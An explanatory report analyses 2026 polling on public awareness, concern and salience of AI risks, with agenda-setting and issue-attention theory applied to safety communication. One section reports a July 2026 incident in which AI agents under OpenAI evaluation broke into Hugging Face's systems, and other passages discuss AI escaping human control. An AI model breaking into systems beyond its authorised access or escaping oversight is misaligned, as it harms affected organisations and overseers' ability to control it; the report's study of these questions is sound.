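# Public attention to AI risk and how it changes what safety communication can achieve

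## What public salience is and where AI risk stands

Issue salience is the prominence of an issue in people's minds compared with other issues, whatever their opinion of it. Pollsters and political scientists use the term to distinguish how much an issue matters to people from which side they take on it, two things that ordinary talk about public opinion confuses. For example, a voter can hold a firm view on fishing quotas but not think about them when deciding how to vote.

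The claimed risks of artificial intelligence (AI) include lost jobs, harm to children and, at the extreme, human extinction caused by systems more capable than people escaping human control. Safety communication is the effort by researchers, campaign groups and some company executives to inform the public about these risks or win support for reducing them. For years most of the audience had not heard these arguments before, but by the autumn of 2026 that was no longer true in the United States. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, described loss of human control as an increasingly pressing concern. Heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, President Donald Trump was resisting one, and data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, had become an issue in major election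 races.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave pollsters a reason to compare AI with other issues. Their figures range from 1% of the public to about 80%, mostly because they asked different questions.

### Awareness, concern, salience and support

Awareness means having heard of a claimed risk and connecting it with its cause. People can be aware of a risk without worrying about it or considering it a priority. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 US adults answered the question "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" between 16 June and 19 July. About 76% chose a moderate amount or more, and only 5% chose nothing at all. Because the question is about AI in general, not its dangers, 76% is best read as a ceiling on awareness of any particular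 risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, uses a stricter test. It asks people what could cause human extinction and counts those who name AI unprompted. Having heard about AI is also different from knowing about it. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45% of adults felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI.

Concern is the worry a person reports when asked directly about a risk. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, respondents rated a series of possible consequences of AI, and 33% called human extinction a "high risk".

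The classic question for measuring salience, as worded in Gallup's July questionnaire (Gallup, 2026), is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer without a list of options. In September 2026, the latest month in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, 1% gave an answer that Gallup categorized under the advancement of computers and technology.

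Supporting a policy means agreeing that somebody, usually the government, should do something. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The four results, 76%, 33%, 1% and 68%, are consistent because the questions measure different things. Annenberg's awareness question only requires people to recall some exposure to AI. To rate extinction as a high risk, they have to judge a danger that the interviewer has just described. They can say that regulation has fallen short without giving up any other demand on government. Gallup's question is the only one where respondents have to think of AI without help and name it instead of another issue. Survey researchers call a question "prompted" if it names the issue and "unprompted" if respondents have to bring it up themselves. Only unprompted questions measure whether the issue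 is already on people's minds.

News coverage of the 2026 polls often confused these quantities. A Quinnipiac poll in late September found that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI development. WSHU, a Connecticut radio station, took this as a sign that AI could play a major role in the midterms in its story *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. Strictly, the result shows which way AI would move a vote if it affected the vote at all. Four days before the election, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems that outperform people at nearly everything. That opposition is evidence of support for a restriction, but it is very weak evidence about turnout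 or vote choice.

### The open question

Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest, "advancement of computers/technology", covers any complaint about technology, so the share who named AI cannot be larger than the category's share. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone from July 1 to 19, and the category fell below 0.5%, or fewer than six people in the weighted sample. It was 1% in August and September, but the full sample's margin of error is four percentage points, so movement between zero and 1% is not meaningful. Gallup's topline for May (2026) has figures going back to November 2025, and the category never rose above 1% in the eleven months from then through September.

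Some worries about AI will have ended up under other headings. A respondent who fears losing her job to AI may have answered "jobs", and one who blames a data center for his electricity bill may have answered "the cost of living". Few people can have done the first, since unemployment and jobs together drew only 1% in September. The table doesn't show how many of the 13% who named inflation had data centers in mind.

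Gallup's question can pick up new concerns. The share naming any economic problem rose from 17% in January 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. In February 2026, the month the war between the United States and Iran began, fewer than 0.5% named war in the Middle East, but by April 8% did. AI had not made a similar climb in this table by September.

A better objection to the Gallup question is that its wording suits some kinds of problem and not others. It asks about the country today, so a person convinced that AI could end human life within fifteen years might still answer "inflation" in good faith, because the country faces inflation now. People also give few answers. The percentages in Gallup's September table add up to 133, or about one and a third answers per respondent, and 30% of respondents named the government and poor leadership. A low score is therefore good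 evidence that AI is not people's top concern, but weak evidence about whether it is in the second rank of issues, where most political subjects fall.

Surveys that allow more answers pick up less prominent issues. In AP-NORC's *2026: The Public's Priorities and Expectations* (2025), a survey by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, respondents named issues for the government to work on in the coming year, again without a list. A quarter mentioned at least one foreign policy issue and 37% at least one political issue, such as gridlock or bipartisanship, yet no single political issue made the top ten. A subject's apparent prominence in such data depends a good deal on how broadly analysts define its category. If Gallup grouped data centers, job losses from automation, chatbots and children, and runaway machines under one heading, the total might well exceed 1%.

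### Ratings, priorities and agreement

Most of the figures that circulated before the election came from prompted questions. The most careful survey was by Pew Research Center (2026), which asked registered voters about 16 issues one at a time. Of these voters, 44% said AI was "very important" to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, 73% for the future of democracy and 68% for healthcare. AI came eleventh, just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and just ahead of the size of the federal government (43%). Pew describes AI as ranking "fairly low".

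Forty-four percent of voters called AI very important, but they could say that about any number of issues. The percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. The question therefore measures whether AI is among the many issues a voter says they care about. Nearly half of voters include it, which is still meaningful for an issue with no settled place in party politics.

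Pew also found a party gap, with AI very important to 54% of those who support Democratic candidates for Congress and 34% of those who support Republicans. Part of this gap may exist because Democratic voters called more issues of any kind very important. Summing the columns in the same way gives an average of about 9.4 of the 16 issues for Democratic voters and 7.3 for Republican voters, partly because the list includes subjects that hardly any Republican would choose, such as investigations into the Trump administration. The gap is smaller by rank, with AI ninth among Democratic voters and twelfth among Republican voters.

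Lists of priorities force somewhat harder choices, because respondents must consider what a legislature with limited time should do. In an AP-NORC poll of registered voters, reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living, seven in ten of ending the war with Iran, and half of reducing the deficit. AI laws ranked level with investigating the Trump administration and ahead of ending military aid to Israel, at about three in ten. The day before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also reported AI well behind the economy and living costs.

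AP-NORC found more support for government action when it asked only about AI. In its September survey, about eight in ten adults said the US government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The eight-in-ten figure combines the top two answers on a scale that starts at "extremely" important. The survey compared human control only with other things the government might do about AI. About half of adults prioritized promoting innovation, and slightly fewer prioritized competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. When AP-NORC asked the Congress question in the same season, half as many adults wanted laws on AI near the top of the agenda as wanted the government to prioritize human control.

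Polls that ask people to agree or disagree with a single statement produce the highest figures for the gravest risks. In autumn 2026, 62% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025, even though AI had moved into the middle of national politics in between. The wording raises this number, because people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, and "could" commits them to very little. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, respondents had to call extinction a high risk, and only 33% did. Both figures are sound measures of concern at different thresholds, but it is a misreading to treat the 62% as the share of Americans who expect disaster or to conclude from the 33% that two-thirds dismiss the danger.

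The gap between prompted concern and unprompted salience was clear in May 2026. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported on 28 May that 40% of registered voters in a Fox News poll thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. In Gallup's interviews that month, fewer than 0.5% of adults named technology as the country's most important problem.

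Polls taken around election day add a third kind of question, about what influenced people's votes. CNN's voter poll of November found that 23% call AI and data centers crucial to their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which AI data centers were a major factor for over half, though not the most crucial issue. Those polls drew on interviews with thousands of voters at polling places and in the preceding weeks. Much of the gap between the two results is probably because "crucial" is a higher bar than "a major factor". Voters are also poor judges of their own motives, and many will say that a subject they feel strongly about influenced them even if they would have voted the same way without it.

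Different thresholds can also mislead within a single article. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults, taken from the Thursday to the Monday before the election. In the poll, 48% of registered voters said the cost of living was the top issue in deciding their vote, and 42% said limiting the construction of data centers was very important or the most important issue. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 48% picked one issue over the others, while the 42% includes voters who may have considered many other issues very important too.

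### What the attention is about

"AI" in these questions covers several subjects that share little except the technology, so a campaigner who reads a figure for AI as a figure for loss of control will be badly wrong. Two surveys asked about enough of these subjects separately to allow a comparison.

| Subject | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026: "high risk" | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: negative impact over ten years |
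|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | – |
| Personal privacy and data security | – | 69% |
| Jobs | 65% | 58% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | – |
| Children's safety online | – | 61% |
| Economic inequality | 54% | – |
| Accuracy of news and information online | – | 51% |
| Environment | – | 48% |
| Human extinction | 33% | – |

The two columns come from different questions, so they can't be read as a single ranking. Annenberg's list covers 13 areas across two waves but includes nothing on loss of control or extinction, so the survey could not have shown either to be a leading worry. Prompted lists often have this limitation because the pollster chooses the options in advance.

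Of all AI subjects, data centers came closest to deciding votes. Pew Research Center found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building them nearby, and 8% like such leaders. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, those who dislike such leaders outnumber those who like them three to one, with 42% indifferent. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% of respondents opposed a data center in their own area or community, compared with 72% in a poll cited by EconoTimes and nearly three-quarters in a Quinnipiac poll covered by WSHU. Annenberg's figure is lower partly because the survey offered a middle answer, which a quarter of respondents chose.

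Opposition to local data centers also grew quickly, although people did not become more familiar with AI or more pessimistic about it. Annenberg ran surveys in February–March and June–July, interviewing 1,241 of the same people both times. In the full samples, the share opposed to a local data center rose from 49% to 61%. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI barely changed (78%, then 76%), as did the share who expected AI to harm the country (42%, then 39%).

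The reasons people give fit that pattern. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers and had them explain their opposition in their own words, as they recount in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Environmental harm came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%, while a broad distrust of AI and its industry came up in 13%. Polling by AP-NORC with the University of Chicago, reported that September in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), found that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the year. Opposition is also linked to wider views of AI. CBS News found that a majority of voters see AI doing more harm than good and that these voters oppose a data center in their community, while those who expect AI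 to help society are more open to one.

On election day, voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures restricting data centers, according to Talking Points Memo. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors building data centers, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The votes are strong evidence of local opposition to data centers in the places that voted, but weak evidence of how Americans weigh the risks of AI systems.

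Jobs are the most familiar worry, and the one where general and personal concern differ most clearly. Majorities in both surveys in the table expect AI to harm employment. But in Annenberg's February–March survey, 29% were worried that they themselves could lose their job or have their hours cut because of AI. Excluding the 30% who were not working, the share was about four in ten. Adults aged 30 to 49 were the most worried, at 44%.

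The parties differ less on children's safety than on most AI subjects. Some 61% of respondents expect AI to make children less safe online, including 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. The corresponding figures for the environment are 58% and 37%. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans see a high risk of greater inequality. Legislators of both parties can find it easier to take up a subject with a narrow party gap, though agreement about the danger doesn't by itself give them a reason to prioritize it.

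Question wording matters most for loss of control. Eight in ten want the government to keep AI under human control, 62% agree that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, and 33% rate the risk of extinction as high (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). None of these polls measured how many people would have raised the subject without being prompted. One respondent whom the Associated Press interviewed, the Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, illustrates how one person can hold several worries about AI. His first concern was self-driving trucks taking his job. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A single interview can't show what the wider public thinks, but a pollster would have recorded Theusch as concerned about loss of control, even though he would probably have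 named jobs if asked for his main worry about AI.

### Outside the United States

The American figures come from an election year with a president who had taken a side on AI, so figures from other countries are a useful comparison. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, France, Japan, Brazil, India and Nigeria, in a survey reported in June (GZERO Media, 2026). Just over a third of respondents placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry.

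AI is far more prominent in this result than in Gallup's, and it ranks higher than in Pew's, where immigration is well ahead of it. The time frame probably explains much of the difference, because a question about the next five years lets people name a danger that has not arrived. The most common fears were lost jobs, loss of human control over advanced systems and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", so people do raise the gravest risk when they have room to describe their worries.

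Countries differed more on whether AI will be good or bad than the overall figure suggests. The United States and Canada had the highest net share expecting AI to make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most optimistic, then Vietnam, India and Brazil. Optimists can still rank AI among the most important developments of the coming years, so optimism in the poorer countries surveyed doesn't mean that AI has low salience there.

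Nearly all Americans have heard of AI, and most say they worry about it when asked, but hardly any name it as their top concern. If salience rises, messages about the risk will increasingly reach people who already know the claim, have met the counterarguments and perhaps have a party position to follow. Those messages might then persuade more, persuade less or begin to serve some other purpose. Advocates sometimes suppose that they don't need to reach everybody, because the rest of the work becomes easier once some share of the public can discuss the risk competently. Research on minorities and majorities, studies of what voters know and the history of earlier technologies offer evidence on whether such a share exists and how large it would have to be.

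## How public attention to a risk grows and fades

People learn about most technological risks secondhand. A news report, an accident or a friend draws their attention to a danger, and they often lose interest while the danger remains much the same. Research on other subjects explains much of this pattern. There is less data on AI, and advocates often draw conclusions that the data don't support.

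### News coverage

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) tested whether the press influences which issues voters consider important. In the autumn of 1968, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet settled on a presidential candidate. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how prominently each issue appeared in the nine outlets, including newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts, that supplied nearly all the town's political news.

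The emphasis in the news matched the emphasis in voters' answers almost exactly, with a correlation of +0.967 for major stories and +0.979 for minor ones (+1 would be a perfect match). McCombs and Shaw called the proposed explanation "agenda setting", meaning that the press has little influence over which side people take but a great deal over which subjects they think about. They also checked whether voters were only following news about their own candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the answers of voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the emphasis in the news as a whole more closely than the emphasis in news about their side.

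McCombs and Shaw warned that these correlations do not prove agenda setting. They had only five main issues to correlate, they compared groups instead of individuals, and both reporters and voters may have been reacting to the Vietnam War. The outlets are less likely to have been following the voters, since none of the nine came from Chapel Hill and five were national. Later studies covered longer periods and found weaker but still substantial links. McCombs reports that most comparisons give a correlation of +0.50 or higher. For the 1960s as a whole, the correlation between news magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question was +0.78.

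The agenda-setting effect is strongest for issues that most people don't encounter directly, such as foreign policy, according to Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004). People can notice some effects of AI themselves, such as a higher electricity bill or a lost contract, but nobody encounters loss of control over advanced AI in daily life. Agenda-setting research therefore suggests that attention to loss of control will follow the news more closely than attention to jobs or data centers, and will fall faster when coverage declines.

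### Focusing events and social amplification

Focusing events are sudden, visible events that draw public and political attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, restricted the term to rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible. His definition also requires that the public and policymakers learn about the event at almost the same time, so officials can't settle on a response before voters start asking for one.

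AI had something close to a focusing event in August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked online searches over a period that began before the launch of ChatGPT. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the best-known expert warnings and an international summit on AI safety, then rose when the suicide stories appeared. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low throughout. The timing suggests that the stories prompted the rise, but searches measure a few days of curiosity better than lasting concern.

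A month earlier, the non-profit that employs two of the paper's authors, Seismic Foundation, had forecast in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) that a single AI scandal involving children, elections or relationships could swing opinion sharply. The search data fit the part of that forecast about attention, but they can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

Some events cause far more alarm than their direct damage would suggest. Roger Kasperson and colleagues offered an explanation in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). In their account, information about an event passes through "stations", such as journalists, scientists, government agencies, campaign groups and friends. Each station chooses what to pass on and can strengthen or weaken the message. People then respond by avoiding a product, suing a company or demanding new rules, and these responses also become news. The effects can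 spread to other companies and technologies.

Amplification depends heavily on what an event suggests about the future. An accident that implies experts don't understand their own technology can cause more alarm than a familiar hazard that kills more people. For this reason, an AI system that breaks out of a test could cause a lot of alarm even if it does little damage. The framework also allows for stations to weaken the signal, so that a serious hazard gets little attention. Because it can fit either outcome, the framework helps explain reactions after the fact but is poor at predicting them.

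### Spread from person to person

News also spreads through conversation. Trippenbach and colleagues cite voting research from the 1940s, which found that people took many of their political views from well-informed acquaintances instead of directly from the media. This kind of spread follows a characteristic pattern over time.

Suppose that *p* is the share of people who are aware of a risk and that each of them tells others at a steady rate *r*. Some of the people they tell will already know, so only the share 1 − *p* of those conversations adds anyone new. Awareness then grows according to

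d*p*/d*t* = *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

When awareness spreads from person to person, it follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. It grows slowly at first because few people are passing the message on. Growth is fastest when half the population is aware, then slows because few people are left to tell. When news is broadcast to everyone at once, awareness rises fastest at the beginning, when the most people have yet to hear it.

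When awareness follows a logistic curve, its log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*)) rise in a straight line with slope *r*. Converting survey results to log-odds is therefore a simple way to check whether awareness is spreading at a constant rate.

The model leaves out forgetting. If aware people tell others at a rate *r* and forget the risk at a rate *f*, growth stops when the aware share reaches 1 − *f*/*r*. If they forget at a third of the rate they tell others, awareness levels off at two-thirds of the population. If they forget faster than they tell others, awareness dies out. An early S-shaped rise therefore doesn't guarantee that nearly everyone will eventually hear of the risk and remember it.

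### Why attention declines

The best-known account of decline is the "issue-attention cycle" proposed by Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Anthony Downs was writing when American concern about the environment was near a peak. As Gupta (2015) notes, the article appeared soon after the first Earth Day. Downs argued that public attention to a domestic problem reflects a regular cycle of interest and boredom more than it reflects changes in the problem. The cycle has five stages:

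1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Downs thought conditions were usually at their worst in this period.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic series of events makes the public aware of the problem. Alarm comes with confidence that society can solve it quickly, partly because Americans expect their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution.
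3. **Realizing the cost.** People discover that a solution would need large sacrifices, often because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit millions of people. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog but also gives its owners mobility.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. By this time a newer issue is usually entering its own period of discovery.
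5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programs created at the peak usually survive, and the issue keeps a higher average level of attention than it had before its discovery.

Downs thought problems were likely to follow this path if they had three features, which AI shares only in part. First, they hurt a minority much more than the majority. That describes job losses from AI so far, but human extinction would kill everyone. Second, they come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, as AI does. About four in five adults in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey had used AI in the past month, and 57% in its spring survey expected AI to help medical research. Third, they do not stay exciting. AI fits this feature badly because companies keep releasing more capable systems, which keep producing news.

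AI also differs from Downs's examples in that the danger may increase after the public discovers it. Attention could then keep returning instead of fading once. But people can get used to repeated alarms, and a slowdown in AI would have the kind of costs that Downs thought discouraged the public.

The evidence is stronger for the cycle's general outline than for its causes. Hogwood (1985) found that government activity, such as the creation of new organizations, peaked during or just after the peak in public concern. This fits Downs's claim that a burst of attention leaves institutions behind. But Nisbet (2006) observed that many studies had recorded waves of media attention, while few had yet specified or tested what drives them. His model includes lobbying, the places where officials debate an issue, journalists' need for a story with a plot, and competition from other issues.

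An issue can lose prominence to other issues even if nobody becomes less worried about it. Respondents to Gallup's question each name only a few problems, so a war or a jump in prices displaces other answers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported the same effect in a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted by The Argument, an online magazine, from May 29 to June 3, 2026. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

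Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two priorities. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two. The figures are rounded, so the small gap between the groups could easily be larger or could disappear. Still, believing extinction was likely made surprisingly little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority. Concerns about jobs, children or data centers probably explain much of the 6% of voters who put AI in their top two.

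### The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys

The longest-running measure of unprompted awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory. Since December 2022, the Observatory has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts respondents as aware if they include AI or a similar term anywhere in the list, such as "robots" or "computers" but not "technology".

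The share has risen in every survey, from 7% in December 2022 to 34% in August 2026. The latest result, which was online by August 19, is based on 300 respondents, so its sampling error is about five percentage points either way.

The table converts the series to log-odds. The last column gives the month in which awareness would reach 50% if it grew from August 2026 onwards at the rate measured since the previous survey. It assumes every survey had 300 respondents.

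| Survey | Aware | Sampling error (points) | Log-odds | Growth in log-odds per year | 50% reached at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 | −2.59 | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 | −1.99 | 1.78 | December 2026 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 | −1.73 | 0.26 | March 2029 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 | −1.15 | 0.35 | July 2028 |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5 | −0.66 | 0.73 | July 2027 |

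In the last row, for example, 34% aware means odds of 34 to 66, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is −0.66. The log-odds were −1.15 in December 2025, so they rose by 0.49 in eight months, or 0.73 a year. They reach zero at 50% awareness. At the latest rate, covering the remaining 0.66 would take just under eleven months, until July 2027. At the rate from April 2024 to December 2025, it would take nearly 23 months, until July 2028.

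Neither date is a forecast. Both assume that awareness spreads at a constant rate, but the fastest rate in the growth column is about seven times the slowest. Each rate also depends on just two small surveys. Sampling error alone makes the latest rate so uncertain that, starting from 34%, awareness could reach 50% as early as February 2027 or as late as December 2029. The projection also assumes that no other danger displaces AI. Respondents name only three dangers, so a nuclear crisis or a new pandemic could push AI out of many answers.

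Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase from 24% to 34%, which has a margin of error of about seven points. The increase since 2022 far exceeds that margin, but the three-point rise between April 2023 and April 2024 could easily be noise.

The more serious doubt is whether the respondents represent Americans in general. The Observatory recruits them through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, so they are not a random sample and probably spend more time online than average. If this bias were constant, it would distort the level but not the trend. The trend would also be wrong if Prolific users' familiarity with AI had grown faster than other people's over the same period, which is plausible because researchers often recruit from such sites for studies of AI. The Observatory calls the method rough, says that some participants don't take the questions seriously,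 and attaches little meaning to the 34% on its own.

Readers have also disagreed about what this level of awareness means for advocacy. One commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* argued that the work of raising awareness was nearly done, since a quarter of the public listed AI as a possible cause of extinction. Otto, who posted the December 2025 result for the Observatory, was more cautious. He thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely, although many respondents supported far-reaching rules. His caution seems better founded, because people can list AI third among possible causes of extinction with very little conviction.

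### The reported fall in concern about loss of control

Some advocates cite a finding, which they attribute to the Seismic Foundation, that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. They treat it as evidence that warnings about extinction have failed.

The two numbers are probably not comparable. The survey behind Seismic's 2025 report covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries that June. One round of interviews can't measure a two-year change, so the 67% most likely came from a different survey, perhaps with different wording and in different countries. The foundation's announcement of the report doesn't mention a fall. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues cited the report, among other polls, as evidence that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%.

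Changes in wording and thresholds can easily produce a gap of this size. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about several AI risks in a single survey. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI dominating humans, and 69% were at least somewhat concerned. The same people were more worried by a milder phrase. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) reports that 58% were very or extremely concerned about a loss of human oversight, and 85% were at least somewhat concerned.

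Comparing the 69% with the 41% would suggest a fall of 28 points, even though the interviews took place in the same week. The supposed fall in Seismic's figures is 31 points, and it is not good evidence of a decline unless someone produces both questions and shows that they match. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also found mixed evidence on how general sentiment about AI was changing.

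Even a real fall in concern would be consistent with the Observatory's series. More people could associate AI with extinction while fewer say they are worried, for example if they heard the claim that AI could cause extinction, remembered it and decided it was wrong.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The summer of 2026 tested whether a focusing event could move opinion about loss of control. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. The Observatory calls this period the "rogue AI summer".

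The Observatory's survey is the best evidence that the incidents had an effect. Its author suggests that they contributed to the rise from 24% to 34%, along with faster progress in AI. But the previous survey was in December 2025, so the comparison covers eight months, more than six of them before the attack. The two surveys can't show how much of the increase happened in July and August.

Other measures barely moved. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about the same share of Americans agreed that AI could endanger humankind in autumn 2026 as in August 2025. Gallup's category for technology showed no meaningful change over the summer. Gallup (2026) also found that the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. Those readings are a year apart, so they don't show how much of the decline happened over the summer.

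Some comparisons between polls are less reliable than they seem. The Argument's poll in early June found that 27% of respondents thought extinction from AI was likely, and an ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in October found that 33% rated it a high risk. The apparent six-point increase could come entirely from the difference in wording.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best baseline for a proper test. Its summer interviews ended on July 19, the day before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Opposition to local data centers had already risen sharply since the spring, but the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI had only gone from 65% to 68%, a difference within the margin of error. A third round of interviews with the same people would show who changed their mind after OpenAI's disclosure. Surveys of different people each time would have to be much larger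 than the Observatory's, with nearly 1,400 people in each to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 35%.

The evidence is consistent with a moderate effect on awareness but shows no sign of a large shift in concern or priority. One possible reason is that the Hugging Face attack was a weak focusing event by Birkland's standard. It harmed a company most people had no dealings with, and the public learned what had happened gradually. The detailed reports came out on August 26, after the Observatory had published its result. The Reuters/Ipsos question may also have missed a change, because people who already thought AI *could* endanger humankind could not report that they now thought it more likely.

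### Risk awareness moments and warning shots

Many people who work on AI safety have assumed that governments will act only after a "warning shot", meaning an AI failure that does serious damage but leaves time to prevent something worse. Oliver Guest proposed a broader idea, the risk awareness moment, in *"Risk Awareness Moments" (Rams)*, a 2023 blog post for the research organization Rethink Priorities. It is the point after which concern among the relevant audiences is high enough that extreme measures "become possible, though not inevitable". He uses "extreme measures" to mean policies that currently seem unthinkable or would be very burdensome, such as monitoring exactly what the largest computing clusters are doing.

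The idea differs from a warning shot because it doesn't specify what causes the concern or how quickly it grows. A disaster could cause the concern, but so could a run of smaller failures, a persuasive film, a few influential politicians or a steady flow of alarming research results. Who needs to be concerned also depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might only require convincing their leaders, while national regulation would require convincing people in government and perhaps the wider public.

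Guest gives several reasons why such a moment might not lead to adequate policy. Governments may have too little time to put complicated measures in place. People who come to appreciate the power of AI may decide that its benefits justify the danger. Countries that all want restrictions may still fail to agree, because each fears that the others will cheat. He also warns that concern about one danger, such as AI in weapons, won't necessarily produce rules that help with another.

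The concept is more useful for planning than for measurement. Guest defines the moment by what becomes politically possible and doesn't specify a level of concern that would mark it. Observers could probably identify such a moment only in retrospect, so a survey result such as the Observatory's 34% can't show whether the United States is close to one.

Those who think a disaster is unnecessary argue that most people care but aren't paying attention, so public statements and minor incidents can be enough. They add that politicians could wait for the first catastrophe from hazards such as terrorism or reactor accidents because it was unlikely to kill them. But if an AI failure could kill everyone, leaders have a selfish reason to act early. The usual reply is that abstract predictions rarely change people's emotional beliefs, so people need something vivid, though realistic fiction might be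 vivid enough.

The evidence on awareness favors those who think attention can rise without a disaster. The Observatory's awareness figure more than tripled between December 2022 and December 2025, before the summer's incidents and without an AI catastrophe. It grew fastest in the months after the launch of ChatGPT, which was a demonstration of ability rather than an accident. But salience has not risen comparably, and no survey yet shows whether it can rise as much without a disaster.

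A disaster might not keep attention high for long either. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and led to an international Pandemic Agreement and stronger health regulations. But political interest and budgets moved elsewhere as ordinary life resumed, much as Downs's cycle would predict.

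## How messages work before and after a topic becomes familiar

Someone who warns about an obscure danger has to explain and defend it to people who have never thought about it. Once most of the audience has heard of it, the speaker faces people who already have an opinion, know some of the objections and may know where their party stands. Research on other political subjects suggests that this familiarity makes some of an advocate's work easier and some harder.

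### The problems of speaking about an obscure risk

Advocates for an obscure cause have to explain the whole case at once. In early 2025 an AI safety advocate complained, in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, that most people thought of AI as chatbots and assumed that programmers had written all the code by hand. Before a warning about extinction makes sense, these listeners need to learn that developers don't fully understand how AI systems work, that a chatbot can become an agent that acts on its own, and that AI may speed up research on AI itself. They can get confused or disagree at any step. Suppose an argument has four steps and 80% of listeners accept each one, independently. About 41% will accept the whole argument. If everyone already accepts two of the steps, the figure rises to 64%.

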